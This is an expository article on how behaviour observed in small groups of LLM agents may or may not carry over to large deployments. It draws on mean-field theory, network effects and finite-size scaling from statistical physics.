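# From small groups of AI agents to mass deployment: finite-size effects and the limits of extrapolation

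## The argument from a small experiment to a large deployment

A finite-size effect is any difference between how a group of N members behaves and how an unlimited population under the same rules would behave. Physicists have long had to deal with such effects, because a computer model of a magnet holds far fewer atoms than a real magnet. The same difficulty now arises with AI agents, because researchers study how they influence one another in groups of tens or hundreds, while companies and private users run them in much larger numbers. Whether a finding from a small group holds in a large one depends on what else changes as N grows.

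The agents here are LLM agents, programs that use a large language model (LLM) to make decisions from a text prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the prompts, keeps the state and processes the answers. In one common design, used for simulated towns and cafés, each agent repeatedly perceives its surroundings, retrieves relevant memories, plans and acts. It also periodically condenses recent memories into more general conclusions. Agents affect one another because one agent's action can appear in another's prompt.

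### What an experiment looks like

Many experiments are much simpler than a simulated town. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the naming game, which rewards paired agents for choosing the same word. At each step a program picks two agents at random and gives each a prompt with the rules, the scoring and a record of that agent's last five encounters. Each agent answers with one of two words. Both gain 100 points if their answers match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt doesn't state how many other agents exist. The game ends when at least 98% of recent pairings are matches, or after 1,000 rounds.

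A run is one simulation of this kind, from a given starting state to its end. The population size, N, is the number of agents that can affect one another in a run. Researchers usually track the group's overall state with a single number, called an order parameter. In the naming game, the natural choice is the share of agents using the first word, which is 0.5 when the group divides evenly and 0 or 1 when everyone agrees.

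Chance affects both the pairings and the model's answers, so two runs from the same start can end differently. A fluctuation is a random departure of the share from its expected value. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that in open-ended simulations, a small variation in a single agent may change the course of the whole simulation. One run is therefore weak evidence, and Flint and colleagues carried out 1,000 runs for each pair of words at N = 24. This was feasible because they had first recorded how likely the model was to give each word for every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from that record.

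### How far apart the sizes are

Most published simulations are small. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) lists earlier ones that typically had fewer than 1,000 agents, such as 25 in a simulated town, 50 in a hospital and 100 in a model of an economy. Teams of agents that work on a shared task are often smaller still, and the survey *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that some have fewer than ten. A few simulators can hold a million agents, but only with simplifications such as letting some agents act without calling the model.

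Deployments are larger, but it is hard to say by how much. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is probably the best-documented open population. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that 184,909 agents had posted or commented there by 6 October 2026, with a peak near 124,000 active in a single week. The site reported over 1.5 million registered agents, but a security firm traced those accounts to about 17,000 human operators. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its service for keeping track of them, between May and mid-November 2026. That total covers many separate organisations and does not show how many of the agents can affect one another, so it is not a population size in the sense used here.

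Even on the cautious figure, Moltbook's busiest week had about 5,000 times as many agents as a town of 25. Few experiments test group sizes in between. Flint and colleagues note that the vast majority of studies compare a single agent with a group of one fixed size.

### Independent agents

The simplest effect of size needs no interaction at all. Suppose that N agents each choose between options A and B at even odds, and that none of them sees what the others choose. Score each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as 0. A single score then has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of agents choosing A has variance N/4. Dividing that number by N, to turn it into a share, divides the variance by N². This leaves

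variance of the share = 1/(4N), standard deviation of the share = 1/(2√N).

The standard deviation measures the typical size of a fluctuation. It is 0.1 at N = 25 and 0.0005 at N = 1,000,000. Fluctuations follow the 1/√N rule, so a group 100 times as large has fluctuations one tenth the size.

Among 25 such agents, one option or the other takes at least 60% of the choices in about 42% of runs. Among a million, a 60% share is 200 standard deviations from the expected value and will, in practice, never occur by chance. A 60–40 split in one run of 25 agents would therefore give a researcher almost no reason to suspect a bias, but the same split among a million would be conclusive evidence of one.

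The expected share is 0.5 at every group size. When agents are independent, a small experiment therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the share in any larger group, and we can calculate in advance how much the scatter will shrink.

### What interaction changes

In a variant of this setup, the agents choose one after another, and each sees the tally so far. The tally starts with one imaginary vote for each option, and each agent picks A with a probability equal to A's current share of the votes. This model is called Pólya's urn. By symmetry, each agent still picks A half the time across many runs, so someone who recorded only the tenth agent's choice would find the same even odds as before.

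In the group, however, every final number of A-choices from 0 to N is equally likely. The standard deviation of the share choosing A is 0.30 at N = 25 and 0.29 at N = 1,000,000. One option takes at least 60% in about 85% of runs with 25 agents and in 80% of runs with a million. Adding agents barely reduces this spread, because the first few choices bias the later ones, which then preserve that bias.

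Some experiments with LLM agents resemble the urn model. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes one by Zhong and colleagues in which 100 agents rated a film in sequence, each seeing the mean of the earlier ratings, and the later ratings were anchored to that mean. Interaction can also have the opposite effect. In the naming game, larger groups settle on the same word more reliably than small ones. No single formula replaces the 1/√N rule once agents respond to one another.

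The best-known general statement of this problem is the physicist Philip W. Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972). It distinguishes two ideas that he thought scientists tended to conflate. Reductionism holds that everything obeys the same few fundamental laws. The constructionist hypothesis, as he called it, holds that someone who knows those laws can work out from them how large assemblies behave. Anderson accepted reductionism but rejected the constructionist hypothesis, writing that the behaviour of large aggregates is not "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles".

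His main illustration is a series of molecules of growing size. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base, so at any instant there is more negative charge towards one end. This imbalance does not last, because the molecule flips about 30 billion times a second as the nitrogen atom passes through the base to the other side. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flip at a measurable rate, although theory says that it must flip eventually. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips. Certain crystals have a reversed state with exactly the same energy, but no chance disturbance would bring them into it within the age of the universe.

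The same laws govern every molecule in the series and permit the same change in each, but the change happens constantly in the smallest molecule and practically never in the largest. Similarly, a group of ten LLM agents might drift back and forth between two conventions, while a group of a million under the same rules stays with whichever it reached first. Someone who had watched only the group of ten would expect the larger group to keep switching too.

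Anderson also pointed out that three or four or ten particles whirling around one another have no rigorously defined shape. "Plate" and "football" become exact descriptions only as the number of particles, N, grows without bound. Physicists call this the thermodynamic limit, and for populations of agents it is the infinite-population limit. Phase transitions, the abrupt changes in collective behaviour that occur when a parameter such as temperature passes a critical value, are also mathematically sharp only in that limit, and a small system shows a blurred version at best. Anderson's example is the atomic nucleus, whose pattern of energy levels resembles that of a large rotating body, but imperfectly, because the nucleus is only partway to being large. Small groups of agents may likewise show blurred signs of large-scale behaviour, but these are hard to recognise without having seen the large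 system first.

Anderson's essay considers only parts whose rules stay the same at every scale, and it shows that fixed rules do not guarantee similar behaviour at every size. It does not show that any particular group of LLM agents will behave differently when it grows. Anderson doubted that the simple physical cases offered a useful parallel to cultural ones, beyond the general lesson that taking a system apart is easier than building it up from its parts. Researchers on LLM agents have nonetheless adopted his title as a motto. In a university statement by Quadir, Andrea Baronchelli, the senior author of the naming-game study, adds that nobody can understand a traffic jam by studying one car. That is a good reason to study groups, but it does not establish how large the groups must be.

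### The six premises

Suppose a company lets 50 copies of a purchasing agent trade with one another. Prices settle near a steady level in every run, and the company plans to release a million copies. To conclude that prices will settle in the larger market too, the company has to assume something like the following.

1. Each agent follows the same decision rule at every population size. This could fail because agents respond to the size of the group itself: LLM agents follow a given majority less strongly as the group grows, according to experiments cited in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026).

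2. No change of collective behaviour lies between the tested size and the deployed size. A test with 20 agents can miss a collapse that sets in before 40, as Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, found for cooperation among simple rule-following agents.

3. The group's average state is enough to predict its next average state. An evenly divided group whose two camps mix freely may develop differently from an evenly divided group whose camps keep to separate neighbourhoods, although the average is the same in both.

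4. Agents' errors are independent enough to cancel. When agents answer in sequence and each is swayed by the answers before it, a large group may contain very few separate opinions, about four in one of the simulations by Wu and Xiao.

5. The experiment ran long enough, and drew enough decisions, to show what matters. A run may end before a slow change becomes visible, and a test of 10,000 decisions will almost certainly miss an event that occurs once in a million.

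6. The surroundings grow in step with the population. Gossip that always goes to four listeners covers most of a group of five and, as Wu and Xiao point out, almost none of a group of five thousand.

If all six premises hold, the company can expect the million agents to behave on average as the 50 did, with smaller fluctuations. The independent agents choosing at even odds satisfy the first four by construction, which makes their case easy. The agents in Pólya's urn satisfy premise 1, since each applies the same rule to the tally whatever N is, but they violate premise 4.

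The conclusion can still be true if a premise is false. The large market might settle for reasons that played no part in the small one, but the experiment with 50 agents would then no longer be evidence that it will. Some false premises can also be corrected for. If agents follow the majority less as the group grows, and someone has measured how much less at each size, a forecast can use the measured values instead of a constant rule. This correction is not possible if behaviour changes unnoticed somewhere between 50 and a million agents.

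Which premises matter most depends on the claim. A forecast of the average price depends mainly on premises 1, 2, 3 and 6. A company that has a thousand agents vote, hoping the majority will be right more often than any single agent, relies mostly on premise 4. Safety testing is usually meant to show that some harmful event will not happen. That conclusion depends heavily on premise 5, because a deployed population can make more decisions in a day than the experiment made in total.

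## The mean-field approximation and where it fails

The mean-field approximation replaces what an agent observes about particular agents with the population average, and it treats that average as having no random fluctuations. The next average then depends only on the current one, which is premise 3. N drops out of the calculation, so the same equation applies to a thousand agents and to a million.

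A researcher can test whether the average opinion is enough to predict the next round's average by starting many runs from the same average but distributing the opinions differently among the agents. If the averages after one round differ by more than chance would explain, the next average also depends on how the opinions are distributed.

### One case, step by step

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave LLM agents an arbitrary choice between two opinions. At each step a program picks one agent at random, shows it the current opinions of all the others and asks which opinion it wants to support. Score the first opinion as +1 and the second as −1. The average opinion m then runs from −1 to 1, and a 60–40 split in favour of the first opinion gives m = 0.2. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion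 came close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. The majority force, β, sets how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent picks either opinion with equal probability, and at very large β it always joins the larger side. When the group is split 60–40, an agent with β = 0.8 picks the majority opinion 58% of the time, and one with β = 1.5 picks it 65% of the time.

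The average changes only when the chosen agent switches sides, and each switch moves m by 2/N. A share (1 − m)/2 of the agents hold the second opinion, so an upward move has probability (1 − m)/2 × P(m). A downward move has probability (1 + m)/2 × [1 − P(m)]. Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by 2/N gives

expected change in m per update = (1/N)[2P(m) − 1 − m] = (1/N)[tanh(βm) − m].

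Call N updates a round, so that each agent updates about once per round. The average then drifts at the rate

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m.

Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, derive the same drift for a magnet in which every atom interacts equally with every other. Their exact version has corrections of order 1/N because an atom does not interact with itself.

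The last step is an approximation. The formula for a single update holds for any current value of m. But in a finite group m varies from run to run, and the average of tanh(βm) over many runs differs from tanh(βm) at the average m. The equation leaves out this difference, which shrinks as m fluctuates less.

Drift stops when

m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. One can look for other solutions by putting a guess into the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating.

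| Repetition | β = 0.8, starting at 0.5 | β = 1.5, starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.295 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.232 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.183 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.853 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.859 |

With β = 0.8, even a 75–25 majority fades. With β = 1.5, a 55–45 majority grows until about 93% of the agents share an opinion, whichever opinion it favors. The threshold is exactly β = 1 because tanh(βm) is close to βm when m is small, so each repetition multiplies a slight majority by β. Just above the threshold, the lasting majority is approximately √(3(β − 1)).

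Consensus is therefore possible only above β = 1, and De Marzo and colleagues measured LLMs on both sides of that value. Even with a 93% majority, the group becomes unanimous only if a fluctuation moves the last few agents to the majority opinion, and the probability of that depends on N.

### What the theorems guarantee

In the 1970s, Thomas Kurtz proved that equations of this kind become exact in large populations. *Fundamental Results on Fluid Approximations of Stochastic Process Algebra Models* (2010) restates his theorem and its conditions. The rate of each kind of event must equal N times a function of the population shares alone. A small change in the shares must change the drift by at most a proportional amount. The starting shares must approach a definite value as N grows. If these conditions hold, then over any fixed period, the largest gap between the simulated shares and the solution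 of the equation goes to zero as N grows.

The mean-field approximation's error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. *Sharp approximation for density dependent Markov chains* (2009) bounds the gap between the expected number of agents in a state and the equation's value by a multiple of √(N log N). Dividing by N gives the bound for the fraction of agents, which is a multiple of 1/√N times the slowly growing factor √(log N). *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains* (2007) shows that the fluctuations around the solution follow a bell curve to first order, as they do for sums of independent quantities.

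The size of the error still depends on the interaction. For β below 1, the standard deviation of m around zero is about 1/√(N(1 − β)), so it shrinks as 1/√N, as it does for independent agents, but with a larger constant. At β = 0.8 it is 2.2 times the value for independent agents, or 0.07 for a thousand agents and 0.002 for a million.

A companion result, propagation of chaos, is that if agents start out independent, any small sample of them stays nearly independent as N grows, because each agent responds to the same predictable average and hardly at all to any other single agent. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this result: the agents must be statistically interchangeable, and no single agent may contribute more than a negligible part of the average. An error shared by copies of one model does not cancel out in the average, because every copy contributes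 the same error.

LLM agents can break these conditions in several ways. Kurtz's theorem requires the event rates to depend only on the shares, and they no longer do if β changes with the size of the group. An agent that always sides with the majority, however thin the margin, has a response that jumps at m = 0, which violates the condition that small changes in the shares cause only small changes in the rates. If every agent reads the output of one particular agent, that agent's influence does not become negligible as N grows.

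### Long times and unstable points

Kurtz's theorem covers a fixed period, and over a longer one small errors can accumulate. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, uses a standard bound to show how. Let ε be the largest error that the approximation makes in one step, and let L be the most by which one step can multiply a small difference between two states. After T steps the error is at most

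ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

If L = 0.5, the error never exceeds 2ε, however long the run, but if L = 1.1, the bound exceeds 1,100ε after 50 steps.

An evenly divided group with β = 1.5 is in the second situation. According to the equation, the group stays at m = 0 forever. A real group starts with a chance imbalance of about 1/√N, which the majority force multiplies by e^(β − 1) each round. The imbalance becomes obvious after roughly ln N/(2(β − 1)) rounds, which is about 4 rounds for 50 agents and only 14 for a million. Chance decides which side wins, so m still averages zero over many runs, even though no single run stays near zero. *Strong approximation of density dependent Markov chains on bounded domains* (2017) points out more generally that the deterministic limit approximates the mean but loses the variance, the skewness, any double peak and the tails.

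Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, found something similar with 20 agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions on a line. One payment was highest at position 12, a second rewarded position 0, and agents earned a little extra for sitting with neighbours. Qian was testing a law in which the group's distance from position 0 varies smoothly with the two payments. The law requires the agents to stay spread out, but they bunched together in all 72 runs. They all went to position 0 whenever the second payment exceeded the first payment's peak, and to position 12 or near it when the first payment was clearly larger. When the two were comparable, runs with identical settings ended in different places.

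Qian's result counts against theories in which a population responds smoothly to incentives. It does not rule out mean-field equations in general, since m = tanh(βm) also has two stable solutions when β exceeds 1. Near the boundary between two such outcomes, though, the average alone isn't enough to predict which one a run will reach. Qian tested only one group size, so the experiment doesn't show how the boundary would look with more agents.

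The equation is much more reliable near stable points. A finite group that has settled at m = 0.859 will eventually reverse to −0.859 by a rare run of chance, which the equation excludes. Levin and colleagues proved how long the magnet's state continues to depend on where it started. Converted into rounds, this time grows as log N for β below 1, as √N at β = 1, and at least exponentially with N for β above 1. At β = 1.5, every 20 added agents make the average wait for a reversal about ten times longer. Prodhomme's *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales* (2020) proves more generally that, near a stable equilibrium, the equation plus bell-curve fluctuations can remain accurate for a time that grows almost exponentially with the population.

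As with Anderson's molecules, such reversals matter mainly in small groups. At the threshold, β = 1, the approximation is poor even for large groups because the typical fluctuation shrinks only as N^(−1/4). A million agents have a standard deviation of about 0.034, compared with 0.001 for a million independent agents.

### Contact with neighbours only

In all the cases so far, each agent could see the whole group, or at least its average. Suppose instead that the agents form a ring, and each sees only its two neighbors and applies the same P to their average opinion, with β = 4. The mean-field equation predicts that more than 99.9% of the agents will hold the same opinion. A ring of 20 agents fits this prediction, since it is unanimous about 94% of the time. But a ring of a million agents breaks up into about 18,000 blocks with alternating opinions, and the overall split is close to even.

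The blocks form because neighbouring agents disagree at about one link in 56, whatever the size of the ring. A ring of twenty agents seldom has any such disagreement, while a ring of a million has thousands. No finite β produces lasting agreement on a ring as the population grows without limit. The average opinion in the large ring is zero, but almost every agent is surrounded by others who share its view, so the average misrepresents what a typical agent sees.

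Agreement is easier in more dimensions, because a disagreement in one place no longer cuts the population in two. When agents respond to the average of their nearest neighbours on a square grid, agreement appears above β = 1.76. On a cubic grid the threshold is 1.33, and it approaches the mean-field value of 1 as dimensions are added.

Physicists use the Ginzburg criterion to judge whether fluctuations spoil the approximation near a threshold. It compares two quantities within a region just wide enough for opinions to be correlated across it: the variance of the region's average opinion, and the square of the average that the mean-field equation gives. Let t be the distance from the threshold and d the number of dimensions. In mean-field theory the width of the region grows as t^(−1/2), the variance scales as t^((d − 2)/2), and the squared average scales as t. Their ratio is

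t^((d − 4)/2).

As t approaches zero, this ratio vanishes if d is greater than 4 and grows without limit if d is less than 4. Four is therefore the upper critical dimension for this model. Above four dimensions, mean-field theory correctly describes how agreement grows just past the threshold, although its value for the threshold is slightly off. Below four, it also gets the form of the growth wrong. On a square grid, the majority grows as the eighth root of t, while the equation gives the square root.

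Agents that exchange messages online form a network rather than a grid. In a random network, the number of agents within r links of a given agent grows exponentially with r, faster than in a grid of any finite dimension, so the network behaves as if it had infinitely many dimensions. Real networks fit this description less well, because a person's contacts often know one another and communities have few links between them.

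Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks*, tested the approximation on 21 real networks. One process they tested was an epidemic in which infected members recover and can catch the disease again. They used a refined mean-field theory that groups members by their number of links. For each network, they set the infection rate so that the theory predicted 50% infected, then simulated the epidemic and measured the theory's error. The last two rows below show artificial networks in which every member has three links and belongs to one triangle.

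| Network | Members | Average links per member | Average links of a member's neighbours | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, one university | 17,420 | 102 | 186 | 1% |
| Internet (connected providers) | 28,311 | 4.0 | 474 | 3% |
| US power grid | 4,941 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 29% |
| Triangles, small | 1,002 | 3 | 3 | 89% |
| Triangles, large | 10,002 | 3 | 3 | 88% |

The theory is surprisingly close to right for the internet network, even though its average member has only four links. Gleeson and colleagues attribute this to how many links each member's neighbours have. A neighbour with hundreds of other contacts is hardly affected by any one of them, so treating its state as independent introduces little error, whereas a neighbour with three contacts depends heavily on each. Accuracy in these networks depends on local structure, and the two artificial networks show that a tenfold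 increase in size need not improve accuracy at all.

The same rule of thumb worked for synchronising oscillators but failed for the voter model, in which each member copies a random neighbour. On the internet network, the simple theory's prediction of how long a single run stays undecided was off by 44%. A pair approximation, which tracks the joint state of two linked members, reduced the error to 8%. All these errors are for conditions far from critical points.

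In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison for LLM agents. They ran thousands of groups of 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds over networks of friendly and unfriendly ties. A rule that predicted an agent's next opinion from its own leanings and the group average scored between 54% and 74%, on a measure where copying the agent's present opinion scores 50%. A rule that used each agent's own ties, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly ones, scored between 75% and 86%.

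Part of that gap comes from the unfriendly ties, which no group average can represent. Knowing who was connected to whom was not enough, because the network rule did worse than the group average for some models when it used a single strength for both kinds of tie. The scores are also for individual agents, so a rule can score badly and still get the group's average right. El and colleagues used one group size for nearly all runs, so their data don't show whether the network rule's advantage grows or shrinks with N.

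### Whole individuals

Equations for averages allow a population to shrink to a thousandth of an individual and recover. Shnerb, Louzoun and colleagues, in *The importance of being discrete*, found that replacing such fractions with whole individuals can reverse the outcome. Their model has two kinds of particle that wander at random. The A particles never die. The B particles die at rate μ, and each also divides at rate λ when it shares a site with an A. If n is the average number of A particles per site, the equation for the average B density has growth rate

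λn − μ.

When this is negative, the equation gives steady extinction. In simulations with a negative value, the B population grew.

The reason is that B particles multiply only where there is an A, and their offspring are born in the same place. Within a short time most B particles live in islands around A particles, and few experience the average conditions. Shnerb and colleagues estimate the growth rate at a single wandering A, in d dimensions, as

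λ − μ − 2dD_B − 2dD_A ln(λ/D_B),

where D_A and D_B are the rates at which the two kinds hop. The last two terms are the losses when B particles drift away and when the A moves on. Take a square grid with an A on one site in ten, λ = 5, μ = 1, D_A = 0.1 and D_B = 0.2. The average growth rate is −0.5, which means extinction, but the rate at an A is about +1.9.

With the same settings, a system four times smaller died out, as the equation predicted, so an experiment at that size would have given the wrong answer about the larger system. Shnerb and colleagues also argued that the B population always survives on a large enough surface. That appears too strong, because *Branching diffusions, superdiffusions and random media* (2007) reports a proof by Harry Kesten and Vladas Sidoravicius that, in a model of this type, the population dies out locally beyond a threshold. Even if the claim is false,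 the equation was still wrong about the larger system. A habit among AI agents that spreads only around a few supportive agents could likewise persist when a calculation from population averages predicts that it will disappear.

### Memory

A group's current average attitude may omit what its agents remember. To test this, Itkin gave the LLM DeepSeek controlled histories of past encounters and recorded how far its stated attitude moved after a new one. The most recent encounter moved the attitude 27% of the way towards the other party's position. Earlier encounters together carried 47% as much weight as the most recent, nearly all of it from the few just before it. Two groups with the same average attitude now can therefore have different averages later if their agents had different past encounters.

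A more detailed description of the state can fix this. Flint and colleagues wrote mean-field equations for the naming game that track the share of agents with each possible memory rather than the share using each word. An agent that remembers five encounters stores ten words, each with two possible values, so there are 1,024 possible full memories. For most models and word pairs, the solutions ended with one word filling every memory. In a few cases with large populations of Llama agents, a mixture of words persisted and kept changing over time, as it did in simulations of finite groups. The method depends on a short memory with a fixed format, because nobody could list the possible states of an agent that keeps free-text notes for months.

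### Agents that perceive different signals

Itkin proposes a classification that predicts, before any simulation, whether an average can adequately represent a population of agents. It sorts simulated societies by what each agent perceives and whether the agent has a long memory. Itkin replaces LLM agents with surrogates, which are low-compute statistical models fitted to the agents' decisions, and measures success by the error when a single average surrogate represents the population.

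If all agents react to one shared signal, such as an inflation rate or a site-wide list of popular posts, the error of the mean-field approximation falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If each community has its own signal, the error stops falling with N and depends on the number of communities instead. If agents see only their neighbours in a network, the error depends on the network and may even grow with N. The social-media simulator OASIS can produce either of the first two cases, because its Reddit-style feed ranks posts identically for everyone, while its interest-based feed shows each community different posts. Changing the recommender can therefore make the approximation fail even if the agents stay the same.

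The result for a shared signal follows from a short calculation. Let x be an agent's state, g the average of x over all agents, f the agent's response to that average, and a the fraction of the old state that it keeps. The next state is

ax + f(g) + noise.

Every agent sees the same g, so f(g) is the same for all of them. Averaging over the population gives

new g = ag + f(g) + average noise.

The average noise shrinks as 1/√N, and nothing else separates the population from the equation. This holds for any response f, however curved.

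Now suppose each agent perceives g with its own random error, of variance σ². If f is a straight line, the errors cancel. If f curves, the average response becomes approximately

f(g) + ½f″(g)σ²,

where f″ measures the curvature. The second term doesn't contain N. Consider households that become more willing to work as a price signal rises, with a response that levels off near certainty. Those that read the signal too high are only a little more willing than they should be, and those that read it too low are a good deal less willing. The population works less than the response to the true signal would imply, and adding households doesn't change that.

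The error of the average surrogate therefore falls as 1/√N until the random part is as small as this bias, and then it stays level. The change comes at about

N* = 4f′(g)²/(f″(g)²σ²),

where f′ is the slope of the response. Itkin calculated N* for two decisions fitted to DeepSeek's answers in EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households decide each month whether to work and how much to consume. The consumption response is almost straight, which gives N* ≈ 25,000, and its error kept falling in every population tested. The work response flattens strongly, which gives N* ≈ 29. Its error was stuck at 0.018 for all populations from 100 to 3,200.

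Itkin wrote down five predictions for each decision in advance. All five held for consumption, but two failed for work, and he identified curvature as the cause only afterwards. The same measured curvature also accounted for a second discrepancy without further fitting, which gives the explanation some support. He then repeated the test on thirteen sets of decisions from models by five companies. The main predictions about shared and community signals held in all but one set, from GPT-4o-mini. The size at which the error levelled off ranged from about 140 to about 100,000. For the DeepSeek decisions, the simulations put that size at about 140 and the formula put it at 29, so both figures are best treated as orders of magnitude.

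The populations in these tests consisted of fitted surrogates, so the tests show what would happen if LLM agents followed the fitted curves, not whether thousands of live agents would follow them. Itkin also offers a general bound on the error as a sum of three terms, for interaction, memory and curvature. He calls it a heuristic because he neither derives the terms nor bounds the constant in front. He does derive special cases, including the shared signal and, to leading order, the independent and community-wide misperceptions.

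The curvature error is less of a problem when extrapolating from a group experiment. It arises when a researcher measures how one agent responds to the true signal and treats the population as many copies of that agent. In an experiment with 50 interacting agents, the measured group response already includes the bias caused by their misperceptions. That response can carry over to a million agents if their perceptions are spread as widely as those of the 50.

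### Replacing the average with a written summary

A single number such as m has the same value for an indifferent crowd as for two hostile camps of equal size. *MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the language model and replaces the number with text. One LLM writes a summary of the population and updates it after each batch of actions, using the previous summary and the new actions. A second LLM then produces each agent's next action from that agent's profile and the summary. Agents never read one another's messages directly, so the amount of computation grows with the number of agents rather than the number of pairs.

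Mi and colleagues tested the method on Weibo, a Chinese social network, using real events that had each drawn hundreds of responses over time. The simulation started from the first real responses and generated the rest. They then compared the mix of sentiments, stances and other attitudes in the generated responses with the mix in the real ones. The rival methods gave the LLM only a user's profile, added a few recent or popular posts, or trained it on individual responses. At NeurIPS 2025, they reported that KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, was 47% lower than with methods that lacked a population summary. They had also trained both LLMs on real data, so the summary does not account for the whole improvement.

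The result suggests that a good summary can represent a crowd when people are reacting to the same public event. But every simulated agent reads the same text, so the method builds in a shared signal, the condition under which averages work best. The study compared the method with human users, and Itkin points out that it did not analyse how its results depend on N.

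## Finite-size scaling: inferring large-system behaviour from several small ones

Premise 2 of the opening argument is that collective behaviour does not change between the tested size and the deployed size. An experiment at a single size gives no evidence for this, but experiments at several sizes can give some if their results change with N regularly enough to extrapolate to larger N. Physicists call this method finite-size scaling. They use it with simulations of magnets of a few thousand atoms to work out the temperature at which a real magnet, with vastly more atoms, loses its magnetism.

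### Rounding and shift

Suppose that each of N agents starts with opinion A with probability p, independently of the others, and that the group then debates until everyone agrees. Let h(n) be the chance that A wins when exactly n agents start with it. The overall chance that A wins is the sum, over all n from 0 to N, of

[N!/(n!(N − n)!)] pⁿ(1 − p)^(N−n) h(n).

This is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. Polynomials have no jumps or corners, so in any finite group the chance of winning changes smoothly with p, although the change may be very steep. A true jump can develop only as N grows without bound. *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation* (Toral and Tessone, 2006) explains the blurring of phase transitions in finite systems in the same way, because the quantities that describe such systems are also sums of smooth functions.

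Finite size makes a transition more gradual. In an opinion model on a network, *Opinion dynamics on social proximity disordered networks* (2026) reports that the change from agreement to disagreement becomes steadily steeper as the population grows.

Finite size can also shift a transition away from where it would occur in an infinite population. Zhu, Jiang and Li (2021), in *The critical behavior of Hegselmann-Krause opinion model with smart agents*, studied agents whose opinions lie between −1 and 1. Each agent repeatedly adopts the average of all opinions within a distance ε of its own. In an infinite population where everyone can talk to everyone, the transition to consensus occurs at ε = 0.4. In smaller populations it occurs at a higher ε, which falls towards 0.4 as the population grows. When the agents instead copied whoever had scored best in a gambling game, the transition stayed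 in the same place at every population size, so rounding does not always come with a shift.

A naming game among LLM agents may also have shown rounding. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) has an LLM decide whether a listener accepts a proposed word. If the listener accepts, both agents discard all their other words. A mean-field calculation for two competing words predicts that the group will agree only if listeners accept more than about a third of the proposed words they already know. At its most random setting, Microsoft's Phi-3 accepted only about 30% of such words, yet groups of 150 still reached consensus. That fits a transition that is sharp only for very large N, but the acceptance rates also changed during the runs, which could explain the result without any effect of size.

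### Correlation length, exponents and universality

The correlation length, ξ, is the distance over which agents' opinions are more alike than expected by chance. A population much wider than ξ behaves like many separate patches, and adding agents only adds patches. If the population is narrower than ξ, it is a single patch and can look quite different from a large population. On the ring in the previous section, ξ is a few dozen agents, which is why a ring of 20 usually looked unanimous and a ring of a million did not.

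Near a threshold, ξ grows as t^(−ν), where t is the distance from the threshold. Close enough to the threshold, ξ exceeds the width of even a large population, and rounding begins. The power ν is a critical exponent, and others describe how other quantities grow or vanish near the threshold. For example, the lasting majority in the previous section grew with exponent 1/8 on a square grid and 1/2 in mean-field theory. On a cubic grid the exponent is about 0.33, according to the review *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011).

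Physicists have found that systems with quite different parts have the same values of these exponents if they share a few general features, such as the number of dimensions, the range of the interaction and the symmetry between the possible states. They call this universality. The position of the threshold is not universal, because it depends on the details of each system.

*Generalized BChS Model with Group Interactions* (Pradhan, 2026) describes agents that hold opinion −1, 0 or +1. At each step, one agent looks at q others chosen at random and moves one step towards their majority or, with probability p, one step away from it. Agreement disappears when p exceeds a threshold that depends on q, which Pradhan calculated as 1/4 for q = 1, 5/16 for q = 2 and close to 1/2 for very large q. But just below the threshold, the lasting majority grows as the square root of the distance from it for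 every q.

If universality held for LLM agents, a researcher could predict how a transition sharpens as the population grows without understanding the language model in detail, but would still have to measure where the transition occurs. Nobody has established that LLM populations belong to the known universality classes. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied LLM agents on a grid and found a different effective exponent for each of three models.

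### The scaling form

The central hypothesis, due to the physicist Michael Fisher, is that near a threshold size matters only through the ratio of the system's width L to the correlation length. Since ξ varies as t^(−ν), that ratio varies as

L·t^ν = (t·L^(1/ν))^ν,

so size and distance from the threshold enter only through the single combination t·L^(1/ν). A population that mixes freely has no width, and N takes the place of L. A group quantity A then has the form

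A = N^(−a) g(t·N^b),

where g is the same function at every size, and a and b are constants built from the critical exponents. A graph of A·N^a against t·N^b should place the measurements from all sizes on one curve. This is data collapse, and the curve can then supply A for a size that nobody has simulated.

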